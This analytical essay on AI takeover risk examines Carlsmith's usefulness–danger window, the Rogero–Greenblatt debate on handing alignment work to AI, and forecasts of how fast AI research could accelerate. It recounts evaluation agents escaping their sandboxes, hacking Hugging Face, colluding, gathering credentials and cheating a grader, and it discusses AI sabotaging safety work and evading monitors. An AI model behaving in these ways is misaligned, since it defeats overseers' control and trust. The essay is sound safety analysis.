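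GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at a Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, during expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with restrictions on its most advanced cyber capabilities.

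OpenAI could call Astra Critical and still release it because the label describes what a model can do with the right tools and access. The company judges separately whether its safeguards make the risk acceptable. Carlsmith's danger threshold already takes safeguards into account, so if an AI system is past it, the safeguards have failed to contain that system. The Critical label also covers the risk that criminals will use Astra to attack people, which could happen without the model acting on its own.

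Hacking ability alone is also not enough for a takeover. An AI system that broke into thousands of computers would still have to stop people from switching them off, and then gain lasting power over governments and armies. But hacking is more directly relevant to a takeover than most skills, because it could help a model get past its developer's monitoring and security. OpenAI's framework lists the company's own infrastructure as a possible target.

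The biology threshold is less closely related to takeover. OpenAI warns that a new pathogen at the Critical level could kill millions of people, but a terrorist could cause those deaths with an AI system that had no goals of its own and gained no power from them. A system also would not need to reach this threshold to be capable of takeover, since it might have other routes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet AI laws in California and the European Union, comes closest to a takeover threshold. The highest of its three tiers for loss of control covers a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can escape human control in ways that monitoring doesn't reliably detect. But OpenAI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, which could happen even if the model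 had no way to disempower humanity. OpenAI also calls most of these tiers exploratory. The framework counts a risk as severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, far below the scale of a takeover.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company used only internally; Astra was not involved.

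The agents were trying to pass an evaluation of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that got stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere, sharing information through channels that OpenAI hadn't authorised and attacking outside systems that might hold solutions. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their instructions, but carried on. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

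The incident shows that AI agents can take serious unauthorised action without a malicious user, and can start cooperating without anyone arranging it. The agents divided up the work and adopted goals from one another. Some set their own tasks aside to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group, a small example of why researchers expect systems with very different goals to seek power. But the agents were far from perfectly coordinated, and some ignored requests from others to stop interfering with them.

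None of this shows that AI had crossed the danger threshold. People regained control. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs, and it later isolated the main model and paused some training. This is better evidence that the threshold hadn't been crossed than the agents' modest aim, because the threshold depends on what AI systems could do, whatever they want. The agents had gained a great deal of access at two companies, but that is far from being able to disempower humanity. In Carlsmith's terms, the vulnerability was local. We can't tell from the incident how close the agents were to a global one, because they weren't trying to take over and nobody learned how far they would have got.

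The break-in illustrates why the definition has to include countermeasures. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the evaluation, and after later tests it believed that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the break-in. If so, the same agents had dangerous options in one setting that they would have lacked in another. This is OpenAI's own assessment, however, and the company has since concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

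There was also a dispute about whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) traces the dispute to February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach High in cybersecurity. Critics claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and said this model had not shown that ability. The agents in July reportedly worked independently for days. Even when a threshold defines a capability precisely, people can therefore still disagree about when the safeguards apply.

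OpenAI later built a test, based on the incident, of whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to 56% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra never did, although it is better at hacking. A more capable model can evidently be less inclined to misuse its abilities, at least in the situations its developers think to test.

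The case for a low safety tax at human level assumes that a company would notice AI systems working against it from within, and the slow response to the incident weakens that assumption. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. These agents had been active enough to crash one of OpenAI's internal services, and a system trying to stay hidden might have gone unnoticed for longer.

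## Whether a window separates usefulness from danger

AI systems can do some useful safety work long before they become dangerous. The agents in the 2026 experiments on well-characterised failures improved the alignment of small models and could not have disempowered anyone. But a window requires AI labour to speed up safety work greatly while AI systems still have no realistic way to take over. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether both can be true at once.

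### Carlsmith's model

In March 2025 Carlsmith published a simple model that starts with a single AI developer and treats capability as one quantity. The capability frontier is the highest level the developer has reached. The safety range covers the levels the developer can handle without losing control of its systems. The developer is safe until the frontier moves beyond that range, at which point it has built something it can't control.

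A developer can extend the range by making progress on safety. It can also get better at judging where the range ends, or hold back the frontier (capability restraint). Carlsmith's proposal, "AI for AI safety", is to use AI labour for all three.

Two feedback loops then compete. In the capabilities loop, which drives the intelligence explosion, AI does AI research that moves the frontier outwards. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely do work that extends the safety range. People can then safely use more capable systems, which do better safety work. The developer avoids disaster if the safety loop outpaces the capabilities loop or produces enough restraint to hold it back. But if restraint means that nobody is building better AI, the safety loop stalls too.

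Carlsmith thinks the safety loop matters so much because, if AI does the capabilities research while humans still do most of the alignment research, the frontier will probably leave the safety range quickly unless developers hold back a great deal and for a long time.

In this model, the window is the band of capability between a usefulness threshold, U, and a danger threshold, D. It exists only if U is below D, and its width is D minus U. The spicy zone is the range above D.

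Capability can be measured by how long human researchers would take to reach it without help from AI. If D were four years above U on this scale, to use an invented number, the window would be four years wide. That width is a distance in capability, and AI that speeds up AI research would cross it in less than four calendar years.

Both ends of the window can move. If better computer security raised D by a year, or better ways of checking AI's work lowered U by a year, the window would be five years wide. But if a company gave its models so much access that D fell by five years, D would be a year below U and there would be no window.

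Carlsmith leaves open whether a window exists. He thinks AI might become dangerous as soon as it becomes very useful, or even earlier. If there is a window, the frontier might cross it too fast for anyone to benefit, or people might fail to get useful work out of the systems or not realise that they are in the window. The window would also be more frightening than the years before it, because countermeasures might be all that prevents AI systems from taking over, and the systems would probably be good enough at AI research to push the frontier past D quickly if someone gave them that job. He still thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI labour now, before anyone has seriously tried to use it well.

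### The case that no usable window exists

Joe Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, almost entirely rejects the idea that a window separates usefulness from danger. The post is part of *Against Muddling Through*, his October sequence against plans that leave most of the alignment work to AI. He responds to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Greenblatt imagined AI systems that outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other fields where people can work from a computer.

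Rogero thinks such abilities might already be enough for a takeover, given how fast AI systems run and how many copies there would be. He also expects the systems to discover that their goals differ from those of humans. All instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities, and an AI that asked a human about every one would get nothing done. Telling it to ask only about the important ones doesn't help much, because it then has to judge which are important. An AI that does this well must be good at reconciling competing aims, so it would probably be good at understanding its own. Its job would also be to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AI systems really want, and it would probably think about its own goals too.

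Rogero doubts that weaker systems could make meaningful progress on alignment. Even if some level of capability were enough to solve alignment but too low for a successful rebellion, he thinks it would be a small target that current tools couldn't safely hit, and he expects the leading companies to go straight past it.

Whether a misaligned AI knows it is misaligned matters less than it seems to. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, replied that he doesn't usually imagine misaligned AI systems being unaware of their misalignment, and that he thinks people could get useful work out of them anyway. This approach, called AI control, relies on restrictions and monitoring that would hold even if the system tried to cause harm. Rogero answered that any AI smart enough to solve alignment is probably also smart enough to escape control, but he left the detailed argument for later.

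A related objection is that plans of this kind put the steps in the wrong order. In *The Compendium* (2024), a long case for taking extinction from AI seriously, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues call this an "ordering error". They argue that people can't rely on AI to provide alignment, because they need alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. In their view, these plans assume that alignment gets solved without explaining how. They don't think human checking would fix the problem either, because people reviewing decades' worth of AI research would be like preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins.

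The plan isn't circular if people can contain the first AI system, because using it safely then doesn't require the alignment it is supposed to deliver. A weak system might be containable, and its research might help people align a stronger one. The objection by Leahy and colleagues is much stronger against a plan that starts with a system nobody can contain or check. Whether anyone has to start there depends on whether U is below D, so the charge of an ordering error can't settle whether a window exists.

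*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, don't expect to solve it themselves, and plan to rely on a method that nobody has ever used. This argument doesn't depend on any particular obstacle. Cotra is less worried about the novelty. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she says that people have repeatedly used general-purpose technologies against the problems those technologies created. For example, cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police also have cars.

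A police car, however, has no goals that could conflict with those of the police. The precedent therefore supports using AI against human misuse better than it supports using AI that may itself be misaligned. Cotra accepts that misalignment in these early systems would be "a huge obstacle" to the plan, but she hopes people could use each generation of AI to control and align the next.

If there is no window, humans have to make radical progress on alignment themselves before AI can safely help much. Some people think even that is too optimistic. As of early 2024, according to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders wanted to enhance human intelligence first and let the smarter humans work out alignment. This would take a long time, so it would probably require a worldwide pause in AI development lasting years.

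### Greenblatt's replies

In the comments on Rogero's post, Greenblatt agrees that people can't fully automate safety work with AI systems that are too weak to rebel. Any systems that people deferred to on all safety work would, almost by definition, be able to take over. But he thinks people could get a lot of helpful labour out of AI while keeping it under control, and use that labour to align the more capable systems that will eventually do the research.

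The plan therefore needs AI on both sides of the danger threshold. To extend the invented example, suppose that handover requires AI systems five years above U, which is one year past D. The systems inside the four-year window don't have to solve alignment on their own, only help humans do enough safety work to make the systems at five years trustworthy. So the plan could succeed even if the title of Rogero's post is entirely correct.

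Rogero objects to the plan because he thinks AI can't make meaningful progress on alignment until it is already capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous. He gives little evidence for this, and the agents' later success on fixed targets counts against the broadest version of the claim. But work on fixed targets may not be enough for the plan to succeed.

Simon Lermen, another commenter, compares alignment to an excavation. If the site is all sand, more people with shovels will eventually clear it. But there may be bedrock under the sand, meaning problems that need a genius-level breakthrough and that no amount of human-level AI labour could solve. Lermen thinks there probably is bedrock. If so, greatly speeding up ordinary alignment research wouldn't be enough, and the usefulness threshold that matters would be the level at which AI can help with the breakthroughs, which could be close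 to D or above it. Greenblatt's reply that less capable AI could also help people buy time or enhance human intelligence would still apply, though Rogero pointed out that neither seems to require AI.

Greenblatt also expects the systems that take over the research to be much easier to align than a vastly superhuman AI, provided they are only just capable enough for the job. This condition could fail if one necessary skill lags far behind the others, because AI might be wildly superhuman at everything else by the time it was good enough at that skill. He thinks this is unlikely, at least if developers work on the weak skills. He also thinks it reasonably likely that AI systems at this level won't scheme against people by default. He still doesn't think the default path is safe, but he claims that more work on this plan would substantially reduce the risk.

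### How much alignment a handover needs

Rogero then asked whether Greenblatt meant that an aligned system steers entirely by human values and would still do so after reflecting on them. Greenblatt said that handover requires something much weaker. The AI has to pursue the intended aims reliably while people defer to it on safety research and on managing the situation. It must not be scheming, and it must be trying to serve people's interests on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. He would also want some form of corrigibility, meaning that the system lets people correct it, and its goals would have to stay stable through the thinking it does while working.

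Rogero doubts that anyone could build such a system without having nearly solved the whole problem. He argues that nobody knows how to give specific goals to any AI, weak or powerful. He expects that the understanding needed to align even a weak AI thoroughly would mostly carry over to superintelligence, so people who had it would have little need for an AI to solve alignment for them. He also thinks that partial alignment makes higher capability "basically zero" safer until alignment is very nearly complete, and he titled a later post in the sequence *Alignment progress doesn't compensate for higher capabilities*.

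Their disagreement is therefore about how much alignment a safe handover needs. An AI might want to do good research and accept correction, but care slightly too much about appearing successful. If Rogero is right, deferring to a very capable version of this AI would probably be fatal, because its goals would still not be the right ones. Greenblatt's conditions would allow deferring to it, as long as the flaw didn't lead to scheming or spoil its work on questions whose answers people can't check.

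But this flaw might well spoil that work. An AI that tends to make its work look successful could easily write a safety assessment that is more reassuring than the evidence justifies. So Greenblatt's standard is demanding, though far short of perfection, and the hardest part to verify is how a system behaves on tasks with no clear measure of success. Leike's group made little progress on such tasks in 2025.

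Neither of them has shown that he is right. People constantly delegate to others whose values differ from their own, so it is hard to believe that partial alignment is worth nothing. But those people can't take over the world. Rogero's claim is plausible only if small differences in goals become decisive once a system is powerful enough, and nobody has been able to test this.

Testing is also a problem for Greenblatt. An AI might behave well inside the window because rebellion would fail, and that would be only weak evidence about how it will behave past D. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects problems to be especially likely when AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because many more actions, including deception, then become possible.

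### Evaluation failure, sabotage and dangerous options

Carlsmith names three fundamental objections to using AI for safety: evaluation failure, sabotage, and dangerous options. Only the dangerous-options objection, that any AI capable enough to help could also disempower humanity, directly denies that the capability threshold for usefulness (U) is below the threshold for danger (D). The other two could make the window between U and D useless even if it is wide.

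Evaluation failure means being unable to tell an AI's good work from its bad. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave the example that an AI might produce a subtly wrong theory of how AI minds work, which people might then use to design the next system. The commenter also saw a reason for hope, since it seems hard to construct a small theory that makes many correct predictions and still contains a fatal error. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* adds that the more work people give to AI, the harder it becomes to tell whether the work is succeeding. If so, evaluation would be hardest when AI did the largest share of the research, which is also when the speed-up would be largest.

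The comments under Rogero's post discuss a fictional case where a window exists but does no good. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a system called Agent-3 is misaligned but isn't plotting against anyone, and it more or less tries to align its successor, Agent-4. As Rogero reads the story, Agent-3 fails for much the same reasons as the company's human staff. It can't tell success from failure well enough, and the people in charge aren't willing to give up enough capability for safety.

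A misaligned AI might do honest work on capabilities but deliberately do bad work on safety, to keep the safety work from succeeding. It could do this even when its capabilities are far below the danger threshold. An AI with no way to take over today could still leave a flaw in a monitoring system for a later AI to exploit. Being inside the window therefore protects people from an immediate takeover, but it doesn't guarantee that the safety work done there is any good.

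Wiblin suggested to Cotra that this was mainly a problem for alignment research, and that AI could more easily help with other dangers. She disagreed, arguing that if a misaligned AI might later want to threaten people with a biological weapon, it has a reason to do a bad job on defences against one. It also has a reason to undermine tools that help people think clearly, because they might then realise that it is misaligned.

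She told 80,000 Hours that people would need to feel good about relying on the AI's output. Until then, they either check everything, which slows the work, or stop checking and give the AI the power to take over. Progress on detecting sabotage would therefore make the window more useful even if neither threshold moved.

### Unlucky orderings

The order in which AI acquires its skills could also ruin the plan. In Cotra's extreme example of crunch time without a window, AI excels at AI research and nothing else. She compares such systems to AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold very well but has no broader awareness. Wiblin observed that these narrow systems wouldn't be very troubling in themselves, because an AI that can only improve the next model can't take over. AI would stay below both thresholds for months, then jump past both when one of the narrow systems found a route to superintelligence.

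The extreme case isn't very likely, because much of safety research closely resembles other AI research. A milder version is more plausible. Carlsmith worries that AI will gain the skills needed for safety work much later than those needed to automate capabilities research. Cotra expects AI to do worse the further a task is from machine learning and software engineering. AI helped her far less in her job, which involved making grants and thinking about unusual questions, than it helped her friends in research. She worries that it may not be much good at moral philosophy, negotiation or policy design when people need it.

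She also expects AI to be better at making plans than at carrying them out. People can rate a proposal for defending against a pandemic, and developers can train an AI on thousands of such ratings. It is much harder to train one to manage thousands of people and robots through a year-long plan. AI might therefore design excellent protective equipment but help little with manufacturing it.

In another unlucky ordering, AI learns to cause harm before it learns to prevent it. Wiblin's example is a specialised model extremely good at designing viruses, built before any AI understands medicine and society well enough to find countermeasures. Cotra responds that people should start now on the work AI is likely to be worst at later. Stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment is a good candidate, because it takes a long time however good the AI is.

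Cotra hopes that automated AI researchers could develop any missing skills during crunch time. This should work best for skills that someone can test. It would work less well for philosophy or safety assessment, where developers would have trouble telling whether the new model was any better. The training would also use up part of the window.

### Several windows instead of one

Carlsmith points out that different kinds of safety work might have different sweet spots. For example, AI might become good enough to help rival developers coordinate before it becomes good enough for alignment research. It could negotiate, look for deals both sides would accept, or design ways to verify that they keep their promises. AI might also become good at forecasting early, because forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong and developers can train on the results.

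The table extends the running example to illustrate this, and all its figures are invented. Levels are measured in years of human-pace progress. U for experimental alignment research is at 0, and D is at 4.

| Kind of safety work | Level at which AI becomes very useful | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Helping developers coordinate | −1 | 5 years |
| Experimental alignment research | 0 | 4 years |
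| Conceptual alignment research | 3 | 1 year |
| Assessing whether the next system is safe | 5 | None |

On these figures, a developer could use AI for experiments for a long time and still have no trustworthy help with safety assessments when the danger began. Humans would have to make those assessments, unless countermeasures raised D above 5. The order of the table is also uncertain. Cotra's doubts about negotiation would move coordination further down.

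The commenter who complained that the model leaves out the differences between developers also thought that treating capability as one quantity was an oversimplification, though acceptable in a toy model. The commenter found the safety range more dubious, because it might mean what a company could handle if it did everything right, what it could handle given how well its staff realistically work together, or what it will in fact survive. The commenter's main complaint was that Carlsmith had sorted the worries people express instead of the ways future AI systems might fail. Such worries partly reflect social dynamics, so an accurate account of the debate could be a poor guide to the systems themselves.

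Carlsmith conceded that his essay risked being too anchored on the existing debate, and he agreed it is generally better to discuss failures than objections. But he asked whether the commenter could name any substantive consideration he had missed or got wrong. He had already listed the many dimensions of capability among the things his model leaves out. He had tried more complicated versions, decided against them, and so far didn't regret it.

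His defence works for the feedback loops, which don't depend on capability being a single quantity. It works less well for the width of the window, because a single figure for D minus U would hide differences between skills. In 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra's hacking skills had reached the company's Critical level, while agents running other recent models still couldn't produce acceptable research on an open question. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that skills useful for a takeover can be far more advanced than some of the skills that safety work needs.

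The claim that AI can become very useful before it becomes dangerous is easier to defend if it is limited to safety work with a measurable target. There it is probably true, and the 2026 experiments are early evidence for it. The case is much weaker for conceptual research, and there is hardly any evidence for safety assessments. Rogero's argument is strongest for these assessments, because an AI that could reliably judge whether its successor is safe might already be one that people have to trust.

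## How long the window lasts

The width of the window is a distance in capability, but people who plan to use it need to know how many months it will give them. The simplest estimate is a division:

length of the window = capability gap ÷ average speed-up factor

The gap is D minus U, which is four years of human-pace progress in the running example. The speed-up factor is how many times faster AI progress runs than it would with human researchers alone. If this factor averages 8 (also an invented number), the window lasts six months.

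The window's length is the gap divided by the factor. Halving the gap to two years cuts the window to three months, and so does doubling the factor to 16. With a four-year gap, a factor of 4 gives a year, and a factor of 20 gives less than eleven weeks.

The factor will probably rise as AI improves, which makes its average easy to get wrong. Suppose progress runs at 4 times the human pace over the first two years of the gap and at 12 times over the other two. The first half then takes six months and the second takes two, so the window lasts eight months. Using the mean of 4 and 12, which is 8, would give only six months. The true average is 6, because more of the time passes at the slower speed.

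If progress speeds up between U and D, widening the window by a year of capability also adds more time at U than at D. With the same numbers, lowering U by a year would add three months, as long as progress just below U also runs at 4 times the human pace. Raising D by a year would add only one month. So better ways of checking AI's work might add more time than better security, even if both widen the window by the same amount of capability.

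Another common mistake is to use a speed-up factor that covers only software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that get more capability from the same chips. AI has also improved because developers have used more chips, and AI researchers can't do much about the chip supply within a few months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both contributions. On one estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Developers have meanwhile increased the computing power in training runs four- to fivefold a year. Software would then account for a little over 40% of progress. If AI made software progress eight times faster and the chips kept growing as before, overall progress would be only about four times faster, and the window in the example would last about a year.

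### When AI improves the researchers

A constant speed-up factor leaves out the feedback behind an intelligence explosion. Most estimates that include this feedback use a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. When applied to AI, the model describes growth in software efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable system with half the computing power.

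More research effort speeds up efficiency growth, but past success slows it, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The return to research effort, r, measures the balance between these two effects. If effort and efficiency both double every year, r is 1. If efficiency doubles twice while effort doubles once, r is 2.

Write A for software efficiency and R for research effort. Four steps give the time each doubling takes:

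1. Efficiency grows at a rate proportional to R ÷ A^(1/r). Dividing by A^(1/r) represents ideas getting harder to find. To keep growth steady, R has to rise in step with A^(1/r), which matches the definition of r.
2. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles research effort. R is then proportional to A.
3. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A ÷ A^(1/r), which equals A^(1 − 1/r).
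4. A doubling takes less time the faster the growth, so its length is proportional to A^(1/r − 1). When A doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

The first step assumes that twice as many researchers working in parallel make progress twice as fast. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table shows the total time when the first doubling takes one month.

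| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings | Fifteen doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.0 months | 7.5 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 5.0 months | 15 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 7.3 months | 66 months |

At the growth rates above, software and chips together multiply the effective computing power behind the best systems by about 13.5 a year, or about 33,000 over four years. If software alone had to close the four-year gap, it would need to provide that increase, which is roughly fifteen doublings.

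The value of r changes the length of the window by about three months over five doublings and by nearly five years over fifteen. But the 66 months in the bottom row can't be right for the running example, because human researchers would cover the same gap in 48 months. Human-pace progress includes a growing supply of chips, while the model holds the supply fixed. Holding the supply fixed makes little difference over a few months, but developers would have far more chips by the end of a window that lasted years.

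If r stayed at 1.2 forever, as in the top row, efficiency would double infinitely many times in about nine months. Some limit on how good software can get must prevent this. That limit greatly affects how far an intelligence explosion goes, but it changes the length of the window only if software reaches it before AI reaches D.

The cases differ less when researchers working in parallel lose some efficiency. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 40% faster, and r stays the same, five doublings take 4.5 months at r = 1.2 and 6.0 months at r = 0.8.

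Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing how fast efficiency and research inputs have grown. They assume both have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at 1. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth from 2.5-fold a year (for the first stage of training, at the largest scale) to tenfold (for the whole training process). With the same growth in inputs, those figures would put r at about 0.8 and 2.1.

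### Published estimates

Cotra's default of about 12 months for crunch time is a judgement about how fast things might go, and she isn't committed to it. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she also mentions windows of two and even six years. She is firmer that, for her plan to work, people must be able to notice the window approaching, and it must last at least six months or a year even if nobody makes a drastic effort to slow down.

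Cotra's default estimate leaves little room for error, because if the speed-up were twice what she expects, the window would be at the bottom of the range she thinks the plan can tolerate. Getting started would also take up some of the window. Wiblin worried that companies might spend much of a short window debating whether to redirect their AI labour, and Cotra said a grant at her foundation could go through two to four layers of approval.

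In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) instead estimate how much AI progress would come from better software alone once AI has fully automated AI research. The amount depends on the initial speed-up, the return to research effort and the distance to the limits of software. They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

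This doesn't give a length until someone specifies the gap. For the four-year gap in the running example, if U were the point of full automation, their figures imply a 20% to 60% chance that the window would last less than a year. More chips would raise that chance somewhat.

Their weakest input is the distance to the limits of software. They estimated it by asking people how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the human brain and having others review the answers. In a discussion of the paper, one author accepted that the real uncertainty was "way bigger" than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range should affect the ten-year figure more than the three-year one, since software is less likely to hit a limit early on.

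The most detailed forecast is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its three stages, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers in research taste, and finally improves itself without needing human researchers. The end point is a superintelligence whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

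Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, reports that with his inputs the model gives a 26% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance in less than three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy, which could make a substantial difference within a year. Another reason is that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

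| Estimate | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI has almost fully automated AI research at the leading company | Superintelligence that humans can't control | About 12 months by default |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI has fully automated AI research | None; they ask how much progress fits into a year | About 60% chance of more than 3 years of progress in under a year, and about 20% of more than 10 |
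| AI Futures Project, model with Lifland's inputs | AI has fully automated coding | Superintelligence, as defined above | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 |
| Lifland's own forecast | AI has fully automated coding | Superintelligence, as defined above | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |

Only Lifland's two forecasts measure the same interval. Cotra's interval ends at about the same point but starts later, because a company can automate its coding while humans still choose the experiments. Her default of 12 months is therefore closer to Lifland's forecast than it looks. If going from automated coding to automated research took a year, for example, her 12 months would equal two years on his measure.

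None of the estimates measures the time from U to D. The window could open before their starting points or close before superintelligence arrives. They are best read as estimates of how fast AI might move through the most dangerous part of its development, and a planner still has to decide where the thresholds are.

The AI Futures forecast is slower than the one the same group made for *AI 2027*. To compare the two, the group considered how long each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take if only research taste improved. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of the newer model, each takes 20% longer than the last, although the doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations. If the first doubling took one month, five would take about 2.8 months in the old model and 7.4 in the median case of the new one. Most of the change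 comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI gets better at research taste. The group now bases that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

That is a large revision for a model published eight months after *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both, trusts the new model less on how fast takeoff will be than on when takeoff will start. He thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about particular inputs.

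The window may also be more likely to be short if it opens early. When the AI Futures Project looked only at simulations in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings that shrank faster than in *AI 2027*, compared with about 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because companies will have accumulated far more chips if takeoff comes later, which could make it extremely fast.

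If the window's length is linked to its date, though, uncertainty about the date also makes the length uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in the simpler model, and that changing just one of the 33 could move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### Bottlenecks that could lengthen the window

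All these forecasts depend on how much AI research slows down when something other than researchers is in short supply, most obviously computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. If AI researchers come up with ideas faster than the chips can test them, adding more researchers mostly increases the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

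In the simple formula, this lowers the average speed-up factor. In the growth model, the second step fails because doubling efficiency no longer doubles effective research effort. How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for fewer experiments by choosing them better. One attempt to measure this from past spending was inconclusive. A company could find out more by giving some teams extra staff and others extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

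A need for human judgement has a similar effect, since it caps the speed-up factor. A shortage of chips does too, because it limits how many AI researchers a company can run at once. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Growth like that can add a lot of AI labour quickly, but it can't continue for long, because the share can't exceed 100%.

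Shortages of data or training chips would make each doubling of software efficiency produce less capability. Getting from U to D would then take more doublings, even if each took the same time as before.

AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model has two parts, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's computing use to almost nothing, the other would still use half the original computing power, so overall efficiency could at most double. Other improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows down until AI gets better at the remaining parts.

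A growth spurt could help or hurt, depending on where it ends. If it ended just above U, people would have useful AI and plenty of time to use it. If it carried AI past D, the slowdown would come too late.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other things. This could delay D if a takeover needs broader skills, such as persuasion or running organisations. But AI might also lack the broader skills that conceptual research and safety assessments require, which would make the extra time less useful.

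### Is the feedback strong enough?

Bottlenecks determine how long each round of improvement takes and help determine whether progress can keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI alone could keep it going, without more human researchers or chips. They find that AI probably doesn't yet speed up its own development enough for this.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from the gains AI engineers report that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents came into use.

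To see where the 15% comes from, suppose researchers make software 1% more efficient. On past trends, this raises the index by about 0.065 points. If a point is worth 9% more productivity, research effort rises by about 0.6%, and with r = 1 this eventually improves software efficiency by another 0.6%. The next round adds only about 0.3%, and later gains keep shrinking. If a point were worth a little over 15%, each 1% gain would lead to another 1%, and the gains would continue.

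The growth model's second step assumes that research effort rises by 1% for every 1% rise in efficiency. If the feedback is weaker, so that effort rises by only 0.6%, and r is 1, each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. If the first takes one month, five doublings take 9.6 months instead of 5.0. This calculation uses today's feedback, while humans still do much of the research. The feedback should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work, unless experiments become the bottleneck.

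The conclusion also depends heavily on the value of r. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same formula puts the requirement at only about 7% more productivity per point. That is less than the 9% Cunningham and colleagues estimate, so their result would reverse. At 2.5-fold growth, the requirement would be about 18%.

The 9% is also uncertain. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues find such figures hard to interpret, partly because workers are estimating their own productivity, but think the upward trend is clear. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

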